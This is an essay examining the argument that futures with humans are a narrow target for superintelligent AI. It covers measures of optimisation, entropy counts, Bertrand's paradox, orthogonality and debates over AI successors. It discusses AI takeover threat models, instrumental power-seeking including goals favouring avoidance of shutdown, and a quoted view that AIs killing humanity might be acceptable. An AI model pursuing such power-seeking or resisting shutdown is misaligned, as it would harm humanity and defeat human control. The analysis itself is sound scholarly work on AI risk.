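# Is a Future with Humans a Narrow Target for Powerful AI?

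## What does it mean to call a future with humans a narrow target?

Proponents of the narrow-target argument hold that futures containing humans or their descendants make up a tiny part of all possible futures, and that a sufficiently powerful artificial intelligence (AI) would bring one about only if it aimed to. The AI they have in mind is a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking, including planning. Much of the argument comes from blog posts of the late 2000s by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and from papers by academics such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark.

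In this literature, a goal is whatever ranks outcomes as better or worse for an agent. A target is the set of futures that would satisfy a given goal. A target can be enormous and still count as narrow. An astronomical number of detailed futures would satisfy the goal "people are alive in the year 3000", and the argument is only that far more would not.

### Three claims that often travel together

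The argument bundles three claims, and it is quite possible to accept one and reject another.

1. Futures with humans or their descendants are a small share of possible futures.
2. A superintelligence could reach nearly any future it aimed at, even a very particular one, such as a thousand star systems full of people who speak Icelandic and keep sheep.
3. A superintelligence without such an aim would miss, and the future it produced would have no people in it.

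The first two are compatible, because futures with people can be rare and still be something a skilled agent could reliably bring about. For example, there are ten billion strings of ten digits, and perhaps one of them reaches a given household. Anyone who knows the number gets through on the first try, and could just as easily have dialled any other. Rarity describes the size of a set, which doesn't determine whether a skilled chooser can reach it. But a caller who is dialling some other number, however carefully, won't get that household by luck.

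Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, makes claims close to all three. He writes that the vast majority of possible arrangements of the universe's particles contain no stars, planets or people, and that only the laws of physics limit what the future of life could be. To reach his warning, he adds that humans are a historical accident and don't appear to be the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, which suggests that an AI with a rigorously defined goal could achieve it better by eliminating them. This is a version of the claim that an AI without the right aim would miss the target. It doesn't depend on counting arrangements, and would be just as worrying if half of them contained people.

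Yudkowsky's version is stronger. In *Value is Fragile* (2009) he claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. (He is talking about worth rather than survival, and the two could come apart.)

Even if futures with people are rare and a superintelligence could bring about almost any future, there is a special danger only if an AI that doesn't aim for a future with people would miss it and that aim is hard to give it. If most of the goals the AI might have would leave people alone, the danger doesn't follow. It also doesn't follow if the AI would certainly miss without the aim but its makers can reliably provide it. In that case the AI's power would help, because it would bring about the future they chose.

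The danger depends less on the claim that AI would have near-unlimited reach than the claim's prominence suggests. An AI that ended human history would have to overcome human resistance, but it wouldn't need the ability to settle a thousand star systems. Near-unlimited reach is mostly a premise for the optimistic half of the argument, in which a well-aimed superintelligence overcomes every obstacle.

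The rarity claim is also less central to the case for AI risk than it looks. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a catalogue from the research project AI Impacts, lays out the standard case in four steps: people will build AIs that pursue goals, they won't work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare, the AIs will be competent enough to gain power, and so the AIs will steer the future somewhere bad for humans. None of these steps refers to the share of possible futures that contain people. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) reconstructs the argument at greater length in order to criticise it, and that version does include something like the rarity claim: if training gives an AI a goal its makers never intended, that goal would probably be bad enough to cause extinction.

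"Narrow target" can also describe an AI's possible goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use it this way in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their book on AI risk: "Caring about us in the right way is a narrow target." They mean that few of the things an AI might care about would lead it to keep people flourishing. This doesn't follow from the rarity of futures with people. A taxi firm's telephone number is only one of many possible strings of digits, yet people dial it often because they need a taxi for many different errands. Futures with people could in principle also be rare among possible futures but a common result of the goals AIs end up with, so the claim about goals needs its own argument.

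### Could a superintelligence lack the aim at all?

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the standard reason for not relying on a sufficiently intelligent machine to see for itself that people matter. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places more or less no limit, in principle, on which final goals it could have. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at every point. His deliberately silly examples are AIs whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on one Philippine island, calculate ever more digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible.

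The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A search for the best plan can serve any goal. The qualifier "more or less" allows for some odd cases. An intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long, and a very unintelligent one might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal.

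Bostrom takes some support from David Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire, but he doesn't need Hume to be right. If some beliefs do motivate by themselves, his argument still works as long as a strong standing desire could override them. There may also be moral facts that would move any fully rational being who grasped them, but an AI might lack the faculty for grasping them and still plan superbly. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks he is irrational, but Bostrom argues that he could still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

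The main objection is that this sense of intelligence is too narrow. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describe a version from the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for skill at planning, but argue that an AI could threaten humanity only if it had a richer intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and revise them. Such an AI, they argue, would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal it started with. Bales and his co-authors reply that people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without going through any such change. This reply seems fair, because the thesis is only about what is possible, and even a few examples of general intelligence with dangerous goals are strong evidence that the two can be combined.

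The thesis supports few conclusions on its own, because it allows a superintelligence devoted to human flourishing as readily as one devoted to paperclips and gives no odds on either. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a human-respecting goal. It also doesn't imply that a bad goal is likely. Bales and colleagues cite the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's remark that safety will depend on the goals future systems develop, which human intentions, training materials and technical limits will probably constrain.

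### Counting the steering in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to put a number on narrowness in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It takes two ingredients: the agent's preference ordering, which ranks outcomes from worse to better, and a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets of outcomes. With a finite list of outcomes the measure can be a plain count. Take the outcome x that the agent achieved, gather every outcome that ranks at least as high, and divide the size of that set by the size of the whole space Ω. The optimisation power, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the result:

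optimisation power = −log₂ ( μ{y : y is at least as good as x} / μ(Ω) )

Here μ is the measure, and each extra bit halves the size of the target. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw odds soon become unmanageable. For example, it would take far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's by shuffling the letters of a book.

Suppose that twenty on/off switches determine the future and that every combination counts equally. Exactly one of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations is a future with people. Someone who sets the switches at random gets that future about once in a million tries. An agent with that future as its goal, and the skill to set every switch, gets it each time and exerts −log₂(1/2²⁰) = 20 bits of optimisation power, one per switch.

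An agent whose goal concerns only the first ten switches sets those as it prefers and leaves the rest to chance. The 1,024 combinations still possible are equally good by its ranking, so it has exerted 10 bits. If its preferred pattern matches the future with people on all ten switches, the chance of people rises from one in 1,048,576 to one in 1,024. If the patterns differ on even one switch, the chance falls to zero. The agent's skill, measured in bits, is the same in both cases. An agent that exerts the full 20 bits towards any combination other than the one with people rules people out.

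So an agent steers only towards the goal it has. Let H be the set of futures with people and T the agent's target. If the agent is indifferent among the futures in T, and each is as likely as its size suggests, then the chance of a future with people is the share of T that lies inside H, or μ(H ∩ T)/μ(T). The claim that an AI would miss H unless it aimed for it means that this share is close to zero for the targets AIs are likely to have. Showing that H is small isn't enough to establish this, because T may overlap H by much more or much less than chance. The example is also favorable to humans in one respect, since a real agent would have reason to set the other ten switches too if they helped it with the first ten. This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals seek many of the same means.

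The 20-bit figure depends on giving every combination equal weight. If futures with people had 90 per cent of the total weight, as they might in an ordinary forecast for the next few decades, specifying the same target would take about 0.15 bits.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post raised a different problem, which is that his formula ignores the number of attempts, the time and the resources an agent used. One commenter pointed out that in some domains, such as a fair roulette wheel, intelligence can't influence the result at all. Yudkowsky replied to a related comment that he was only measuring the size of the region hit, not how hard any particular search for it would be. That is a reasonable choice, but it means the number of bits doesn't show whether an agent can reach a target. For example, setting twenty switches in a particular pattern and getting twenty fair coins to land heads without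 touching them are both 20-bit results, but the first takes a minute and no amount of intelligence can achieve the second. Yudkowsky says that exact figures are impossible to get for most real problems, and he offers the formula as a standard to think with.

### Steering that survives disturbance

A second definition is based on how a result comes about. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from any of a wide range of starting points towards a small set of end states, even when disturbed along the way. He calls the starting points the basin of attraction and the end states the target configuration set.

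One of Flint's examples is a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a few walls, the builders replace them and still finish the house, only later. Billiard balls in motion are the opposite case, because nudging one by a few inches probably changes where they all come to rest. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is in between, because it recovers from a push but a barrier across the slope stops it. A robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, so the ball would reach the same place despite many more kinds of interference. Flint takes this robustness as the mark of optimisation, whereas Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final state is.

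Flint also asks whether a microscopic change could give a system a different target. It generally couldn't for the ball in the valley, but it easily could for a robot that carries a vase to a chosen spot. Altering a few of the robot's memory registers would send the vase somewhere else and leave the robot's skills unchanged. People who claim that a superintelligence could reach nearly any future are imagining a vastly larger machine of this kind, equally able to produce cities or paperclips depending on a small part of its contents.

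Flint treats life on Earth as an optimising system too, and describes an existential catastrophe as the moment when that system passes the outer edge of its basin. This usefully corrects the switches example, because people rebuild after wars and replant after bad harvests, so the actual future is nothing like a random draw from all possible arrangements. On this picture, the threat is a second, stronger optimising system whose end states don't include people, and which would recover from human attempts to stop it much as the builders recover from missing walls. Neither definition is final, and *Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, still lists an exact definition of optimisation among the group's core research problems.

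One objection to the argument is that physics limits what any agent can reach. Magnus Vinding's *What might we infer about optimized futures?* argues that technology probably has some fundamental limits, even if current estimates of them are wrong. An objection from the other side is that goals are hard to specify, which counts against the hope of simply giving a superintelligence the right one. Tegmark concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that is both definable and desirable.

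## How small is the share of possible futures that contain people?

The most literal way to find this share is to list every possible arrangement of the universe's particles, weight them equally, and calculate the fraction that includes people. Tegmark has a list like this in mind when he says that the vast majority of arrangements contain no people. He puts the total at more than a googolplex, which is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. He doesn't say how many arrangements include people, but textbook physics gives a rough idea of the scale for one human body.

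### A body and its vapour

The calculation uses entropy, which depends on how many exact states fit a coarse description. An exact state fixes what every particle is doing. A coarse description, such as "45 kilograms of liquid water", leaves those details open, so a great many exact states fit it. Ludwig Boltzmann's formula connects the two:

S = k ln W

Here S is the entropy, W is the number of exact states that fit the description, and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Since entropy grows only with the logarithm of W, a modest difference in entropy means an enormous difference in the number of states.

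A human body contains roughly 45 kg of water. At its boiling point of 373 kelvin, water takes about 2.26 million joules per kilogram to vaporise, so 45 kg takes about 1.02 × 10⁸ joules. Dividing this heat by the temperature gives the rise in entropy, about 2.7 × 10⁵ joules per kelvin. Dividing that by Boltzmann's constant, k, gives about 2 × 10²⁸, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the numbers of microscopic arrangements in the vaporised and intact states. The intact state therefore has about e^(−2 × 10²⁸) times as many arrangements as the vaporised one. Written as a decimal, that number has more than 8 × 10²⁷ zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit.

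This figure covers only the water, and whatever supplies the heat loses entropy. A source as hot as the surface of the Sun, at about 6,000 kelvin, would lose only about 6 per cent of the entropy the water gained, but a source at 373 kelvin would lose as much as the water gained. So the ratio compares two sets of arrangements of the same water, but doesn't predict which set the water will end up in.

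A bigger problem is that the calculation isn't specific to people. It would give the same answer for 45 kg of pond water. By this count, a city of machines is far rarer than a single person, mostly because it is so much bigger. Iron takes roughly 6 million joules per kilogram to vaporise at about 3,100 kelvin, so arrangements with a million tonnes of it in one piece are something like e^(−10³⁵) times as numerous as arrangements with the same iron as vapour.

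An AI that covered the Earth with factories, paperclips or towns full of people would therefore have produced an extremely rare arrangement of matter. The count separates organised matter from matter in its most disordered state. Tegmark mentions that a closed system without gravity drifts towards that state until everything is uniform and nothing changes, which physicists call heat death. Almost any goal that a person would think of giving an AI, or worry about an AI having, requires organised matter. People could be common among the organised arrangements, however rare they are among all possible ones.

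### Why give every arrangement the same weight?

The usual justification for equal weights is the principle of indifference, named by the economist John Maynard Keynes. Under this principle, someone who knows of no reason to expect one alternative over another should treat them all as equally probable. Drory (2015) points out in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* that the principle has worked well for coin flips, gambling games and counting configurations in the physics of heat.

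In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that shows how treating all possibilities as equally likely can go wrong. A chord is a straight line that joins two points on a circle. Bertrand asked how likely a randomly chosen chord is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle. There are at least three reasonable ways to calculate this probability.

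1. Start the chord at one corner of the triangle and choose its direction at random. The possible directions cover 180 degrees, and the chord is longer than a side if it passes through the triangle's 60-degree corner. The probability is 1/3.
2. Choose at random how far the chord's midpoint is from the centre of the circle. The chord is longer than a side if that distance is less than half the radius. The probability is 1/2.
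3. Choose the midpoint at random from the whole area inside the circle. The long chords have their midpoints in an inner circle with half the radius, and so a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all values of some quantity as equally likely, but a probability that is even over one quantity is uneven over another. For example, a thin ring near the edge of the circle has a much larger area than an equally thin ring near the centre. Treating all distances from the centre as equally likely therefore puts more midpoints near the centre, and produces more long chords, than treating equal areas as equally likely to contain a midpoint.

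The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought Bertrand's question did have a single answer. The question doesn't mention the circle's size, position or orientation, so Jaynes argued that the answer shouldn't depend on any of them. If it doesn't depend on orientation or size, the possible distributions form a family with one free number, q, and the probability of a long chord is (1/2)^q, which can still be anything between 0 and 1. If it doesn't depend on position either, q must equal 1, and the probability is 1/2. Jaynes also threw long straws at a circle on the floor, and the chords they made fitted his prediction.

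Drory objects that Jaynes had straws in mind from the start. Moving the circle changes the chord in the way Jaynes's equations require only if the line was thrown without regard to where the circle was. If someone picks chords another way, say by choosing a point on the edge and then a direction, the same three symmetries lead to different equations. Drory derives 1/3 and 1/4 from them as well as 1/2, so the straw experiment confirmed Jaynes's answer only for thrown straws.

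The principle still has defenders. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) argues that the problem has a unique solution as long as the question is unambiguous and the principle is applied at the level where the random choice happens. This resembles Drory's view, since both depend on knowing how somebody picks the chord. Swanson (2025) writes in *The Principles of Probability* that ordinary probability theory has no rigorous version of the principle. He builds a system of logic that has one and applies it to Bertrand's paradox, among other examples.

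Equal weights work for a gas in a sealed box because constant collisions shuffle its particles. No such shuffling decides what the Earth will be like in a thousand years. Sunlight, living things and deliberate plans all keep matter away from its most disordered state. "A random future" is as incomplete as "a random chord" without some process that picks futures the way Jaynes's throws picked chords, and the tiny number above depends on a choice to count exact states.

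### Three other ways to weigh the possibilities

One alternative is to count coarse descriptions. This is closer to how people think about the future, but the result depends on how they divide up the possible futures, even when nothing about the world changes. With just two descriptions, "people" and "no people", the share with people is a half. If someone divides the futures with people according to which of ten languages is most widely spoken, the share rises to 10 out of 11. If they then divide the futures without people according to which of a thousand materials covers most of the land, it falls to 10 out of 1,010, or just under 1 per cent.

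In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) criticises a well-known theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues for the same weakness. The theorem covers an agent that can enter one of two rooms, each containing several states, or a single shutdown state that it can never leave. However rewards are assigned to the states, at least as many ways of shuffling those rewards favour entering a room as favour shutdown, and in this sense "most" goals favour staying switched on.

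Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent moves about forever doing harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour going there and staying. Turner and his colleagues could accept this, in which case there is an easy way to make such agents harmless. Or they could reply that any sensible agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but making it means giving up the idea that we can predict what agents will do by counting states.

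Another option is to weight the goals an AI might have, rather than futures, by the length of their shortest descriptions. If a goal's shortest description as a computer program is n bits long, it gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This avoids one fault of plain counting, because complicated possibilities no longer outweigh everything else just by being numerous. Gyges makes this point in *Counting Arguments and AI* about a similar weighting in the theory of ideal reasoners, where simple hypotheses hold nearly all of the weight even though there are infinitely many complicated ones.

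It isn't clear whether favouring goals with short descriptions makes a future with people more or less likely. "Calculate more digits of pi" is a short goal, while "a future in which people live well" looks like a long one, but a short goal might happen to leave people alone. A deeper difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. Someone could design a programming language in which a single symbol means "keep people flourishing", which would make that goal one of the simplest in that language. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) note in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs, can make the probability of a given goal as large or as small as one likes.

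Switching between two particular languages can change a goal's weight only by a limited factor. If a program that translates one into the other is c bits long, no shortest description grows by more than c bits in translation. But even a 1,000-bit translator, which is tiny by the standards of ordinary software, allows a goal's weight to change by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. To apply this measure to real AIs, someone would have to show which goals are simple for the training process that produces them.

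The remaining measure is forecast probability, meaning how likely each future is given what the world is like now. Unlike the others, it has a starting point. Gyges gives the example of the protein that lets people see green. It is so long that chance would be extremely unlikely to assemble it from scratch, but it is about 96 per cent similar to the protein for seeing red, so evolution could get from one to the other quite easily. In the same way, a random arrangement of atoms would be extremely unlikely to produce Lagos, but because the city already exists, the probability that it will still be there next Tuesday is very close to 1.

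Forecasts get much harder once they have to cover the arrival of a superintelligence. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 post, contrasts this with the risk from asteroids. Routine observations of orbits bear directly on the chance of a collision, so people who start with different opinions end up with similar numbers. Another year without an AI catastrophe fits equally well with the theory that AI is safe and the theory that the catastrophe comes later. By Bayes's rule, the odds after seeing some evidence are the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely that evidence is under one theory than the other. If it is equally likely under both, the multiplier is 1, so someone who began at 10 per cent and someone who began at 90 per cent both stay where they were.

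The post adds that the same news can lead people to opposite conclusions. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one person will conclude that AI is outrunning human control, and another that governments have had a useful warning. The post is convincing that uneventful years fit both theories, but it goes too far in treating all the evidence so far as equally compatible with both. For example, researchers can test what an AI does in situations its training didn't cover, and people who think developers can control its goals should expect different results than people who think they can't.

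### Which measure does the argument need?

Cross and colleagues define an optimiser in a way that helps to settle this. They begin with a prior, a probability for each state of the world before the agent does anything, and then raise the agent's optimising power, k. At k = 0 the probabilities are just the prior. As k grows, they concentrate on the states the agent values most. One formula that behaves like this, for a finite list of states, is:

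probability of x = p(x)e^(k·g(x)) / Σ p(y)e^(k·g(y))

Here p is the prior, g(x) is the value the agent places on state x, and the sum in the denominator runs over all states so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two possible futures, one with people and one without, and the one with people has a prior probability of 90 per cent. An AI gives the future with people a value of 0 and the empty one a value of 1. With no optimising power (k = 0), the chance of people is 90 per cent. It falls to about 6 per cent at k = 5 and about 0.04 per cent at k = 10. Now suppose the future with people starts at one in a million, but the AI values it at 1 and the empty future at 0. By k = 20, the chance of people is about 99.8 per cent. With enough optimising power, the AI's preference between the two futures matters far more than how rare either was to begin with.

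The prior does still matter wherever the AI is indifferent. With this formula, two futures that the AI values equally keep the same odds relative to each other at every value of k. So the chance that people survive under a very powerful AI comes to roughly this:

P(people) = Σ P(the AI has goal g) × P(people | the AI achieves g)

where the sum covers all the goals it might have. Both terms on the right are forecasts. The first is about what goals AIs will end up with, and the second is about what happens to people as a side effect of an AI getting what it wants. A list of all possible arrangements of particles gives neither of them. Description lengths could help with the first, if training really does favour goals that are simple in some known language.

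The count of exact states is relevant in one case, where an AI tears apart nearly everything on Earth for materials and energy without caring how the leftovers end up. The leftovers would then be arranged more or less at random, with essentially no chance of including people. If the AI left most things where they were, a better guide would be the ordinary forecast that people who are alive and undisturbed mostly go on living. Whether an AI with some unrelated goal would disturb nearly everything depends on its incentives, which can't be determined by counting possible futures.

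### Is the share small by nearly every measure?

A natural reply is that the choice of measure hardly matters, because the human share will be small under any measure that wasn't designed with humans in mind. A reader made this argument in 2026 in a comment on *counting arguments in ai safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses Bertrand's paradox to criticise claims about the goals of future AIs. The post compares choosing a measure to choosing a map projection, such as the Mercator, which makes Greenland look almost as big as Africa. The reader answered that there are many ways to spread one's uncertainty over possible minds, and that minds that value human happiness take up little of the space in almost all of them.

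The post's writer replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. "Almost none" only means something if there is a way to assign sizes to sets of measures, and that choice is as open as the choice of the original measure. The reply is logically correct, but a weaker point still has some force: a measure has to include specific information about humans to give them a large share. The same is true of ordinary forecasts, which give people a large share of the possibilities for next year because they include the information that eight billion people are alive today.

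The reader then made the argument more concrete. Of all the possible settings of an enormous neural network's internal numbers, only a tiny fraction would produce a superintelligence, and only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. The post's writer thought this was a more reasonable place to start, but said that the same reasoning fails in biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals because natural selection favours them. We don't know how hard it is to set up a selection process that favours AIs which leave people alive, and we can't find out by counting possible networks.

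Another reader complained that this is an objection to all reasoning about new situations, not just counting. The complaint is partly right, because people have to begin somewhere and any starting point involves choices like these. The post's writer had already conceded that counts give some evidence, though it is weaker the further the counting is from how developers actually train AI systems. He also declined to start from even odds between a good outcome and a bad one. Someone who says fifty-fifty because the AI either kills everyone or doesn't has also picked a measure, one that gives two coarse descriptions equal weight, and has no better reason for it than Tegmark has for counting particles.

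## Which futures would count as hitting the target?

"A future with humans or their descendants" can be defined in several ways, some much broader than others. An AI could bring about a future that meets the broadest definition but lacks nearly everything the AI's makers cared about.

| Target, from widest to narrowest | A future that hits it | A future that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants of some kind | A civilisation of AIs that carries on human learning and art, with no biological humans | Automated factories with nobody to benefit from them |
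| Biological humans alive somewhere | A few thousand people in a reserve that an AI runs | A world whose people have all moved into computers |
| Humans living in a given culture and in charge of their own affairs | Self-governing farmers who speak Icelandic and keep sheep | The same farms a few centuries later, when everyone speaks English |
| A near-best future | One with at least 90 per cent of the value that was within reach | A peaceful and pleasant one with 5 per cent of it |

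The top three targets are nested, because a self-governing human culture includes living humans, and those humans descend from people alive today. Of the three, only the widest contains every near-best future. A near-best future might have no biological humans, if the best possible lives are digital, and on many moral views it wouldn't preserve any present-day culture unchanged. So it isn't by definition the narrowest target, and showing that it is narrow at all requires an argument about value.

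### Who counts as a descendant?

Genetically altered humans are an easier case than uploads, which are human minds copied into software, or AIs that never had a biological ancestor. In *No Easy Eutopia*, a 2025 essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say humanity goes extinct if the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. Any of these successors could therefore count as survival, even in a world with only AIs. A drawback of this definition is that two people could agree on every physical fact about such a world and still disagree about whether humanity had died out, because they disagreed about whether the AIs' lives had value.

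Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1984 to 1993, argues in the Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that future human-level AIs will literally be our descendants. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person shape how they and their descendants behave, and says that most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. People are now passing some of these on to AIs, including laughter, friendship, music and law, and AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass them on again. Hanson compares fear of AI to banning people from leaving Earth because those living in space might one day outnumber those who stayed. He argues that until anyone lives in space, there is no rival group to oppose, since the people who would live there are also our descendants.

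The analogy works only if AIs inherit roughly what space settlers would. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith objects that Hanson is too quick to conclude that AIs will have values like ours because developers will train them to fit into the human economy. An AI that learns from human writing absorbs a great deal of human culture, but it could do so without adopting human values. Hanson also says that natural selection favours people who favour their descendants, however strange those descendants are. That may be true, but people have no obligation to want what natural selection favours, and many already use contraception to pursue other goals.

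Hanson's other argument, that our biological descendants will be quite unlike us, would still matter if AIs turned out to be quite unlike us too. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he assumes that humans are very flexible in the cultures they can adopt, that cultures have changed greatly over the last 100,000 years, roughly in step with technology and the economy, and that technology and the economy will probably change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so. If all three assumptions are right, our descendants will soon have very different values, and some of us may still be alive when they become more powerful than we are. In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson adds that descendants have always changed their values and won most conflicts with their living ancestors, yet had their ancestors' support anyway. He concedes that a single AI that suddenly overtook everyone would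 be less likely than a whole world of successors to respect the property of the people left behind.

*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by Frank Lantz, recounts an exchange in which Katja Grace doubts that human values have changed so much. She suggests that instrumental values change a lot while a core of others, such as experiencing happiness, stays much the same. Hanson answers that ancient people cared little about happiness compared with us. Grace also suggests that an AI could have any values at all, whereas human biology might limit how far human values can go. If she is right, there is a principled reason to worry more about the values of AIs than about those of our great-grandchildren.

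For the sake of argument, Carlsmith grants Hanson's forecast and supposes that human values would drift, even without AI, until future people cared about things as worthless to us as paperclips. He argues that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer it more, and no reason to relax about AI. This seems right, since the prospect of losing what we value through drift doesn't make losing it to AI any better.

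A few prominent technologists would accept successors even after a violent takeover. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AIs with rewards). Sutton asks whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone, given that humans needn't be the final form of intelligent life. Others who expect AI to succeed humanity set conditions. Daniel Faggella hosts a series of interviews about what would make a "worthy successor", and in the episode with Robin Hanson the condition is that a successor must be adaptive.

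Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to strange bodies or minds that run on computer chips. They write in *Losing the Future* that they hardly care whether our descendants in a billion years have two eyes or five, as long as there are people who care about one another and live full lives. They disagree with Sutton because they expect a hastily built superintelligence to leave a future with nobody who could enjoy anything. If forced to make up a number, they would put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower.

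Soares illustrates the worry with a parable about an AI that fills galaxies with puppet shows. Every show is complex and different from the others, but there is no audience and the puppets feel nothing. The shows descend from human culture in Hanson's sense, because the AI learned its drives from training on human material. If the shows don't count as a worthwhile succession, "descendants of some kind" must include somebody who has a life. That makes the widest target narrower than it first sounds.

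### Keeping people alive and keeping a culture

A population can flourish for a thousand years without keeping its culture intact. Suppose a culture consists of ten practices, such as a language, a faith and a way of farming, and each has an independent 99 per cent chance of passing intact from one generation to the next. After forty generations, or about a thousand years, each practice has a 67 per cent chance of having survived, but the chance that all ten have survived is below 2 per cent.

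Strong commitment to a practice doesn't always protect it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Mormon polygamy in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy as a defining part of its religion until the United States government pressured it intensely. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

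An AI could shield a community from outside pressure of this kind, but change also comes from within. Children adopt new slang, someone invents a better fence, and a few people lose their faith and persuade their friends. To keep the culture fixed, the AI would have to restrict what people could say, learn and build, and overrule them whenever enough of them wanted something different. The people would then no longer govern themselves. So a goal that includes both a fixed culture and self-government can be impossible to satisfy for long, unless the people happen to keep choosing what their ancestors chose.

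Hanson says that ancestors could stop their descendants' values from changing only by gaining unprecedented powers over them. A superintelligence that could stabilise a chosen order for a very long time would be one such power. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want anyone to use a superintelligence this way. They call a civilisation locked into 21st-century values "outright dystopian" and ask readers to imagine that someone had frozen morality thousands of years ago.

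Carlsmith looks for a way to influence the future without fixing its values in place. He thinks it proves little that people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make them more Greek, because almost any being is glad of whatever process gave it its own values. Even beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad that nobody had interfered with their values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after careful reflection, would be glad that they hadn't controlled us more. If good arguments would have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

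This suggests aiming for a future that can change for reasons we would accept on reflection. That target is wider than preserving any particular culture, because it doesn't require people to keep the same language or livestock. It is also harder to describe to a machine than "keep these people alive", because nobody has a full list of the reasons they would accept.

### When one value is missing

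Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that a future could be nearly worthless even if its minds shared almost all human values.

- A mind has every human value except the dislike of monotony. It finds one extremely good experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind has the feelings that people enjoy most, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything. It feels as if it has made a great discovery or helped a friend, without having done either.
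- A mind values everything that people value except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible.

He claims that more than one omission would do this much damage, though not that every one would. He is also happy for the future to be deeply foreign to us, with trade in goods we can't imagine and people whose lives we could never understand. But he claims that only minds that inherited a liking for variety and discovery would create this kind of strangeness, and that minds without it would mostly produce something dull.

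One objection is that all intelligent minds must get bored, because boredom was useful enough to evolve in humans and a mind that never tried anything new would fall behind. Yudkowsky replies that only a limited amount of exploration is useful. If a hundred machines each pay a different fixed sum per button press, an efficient player tries each machine once and then presses the best one forever. A human would soon find this unbearable, even though switching machines would earn less.

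The objection is stronger if many minds compete. If rivals keep changing the payouts, a player has to keep exploring, so competition might preserve something that looks like curiosity. An AI with no rivals would face much less of this pressure, and Yudkowsky's examples are most convincing for that case. Even among competitors, though, the surviving trait might be a search for advantage, without any pleasure in novelty for its own sake.

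The examples also depend on how hard the mind pursues what it values. A person who never got bored might simply be placid and would still live among people who did, but the same gap in a superintelligence would affect everything it controlled. Because these are thought experiments, they can show that some single omissions would be disastrous, but not how many of the mistakes developers might really make would be. A slightly weaker sense of humour would presumably do much less harm than the loss of consciousness.

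The future could also lose most of its value even if humans survive. An AI with no concept of boredom might keep ten billion people alive and contented in the same pleasant afternoon, repeated forever. That future contains biological humans, so it meets a target that many people would call safe.

### The arithmetic of a near-best future

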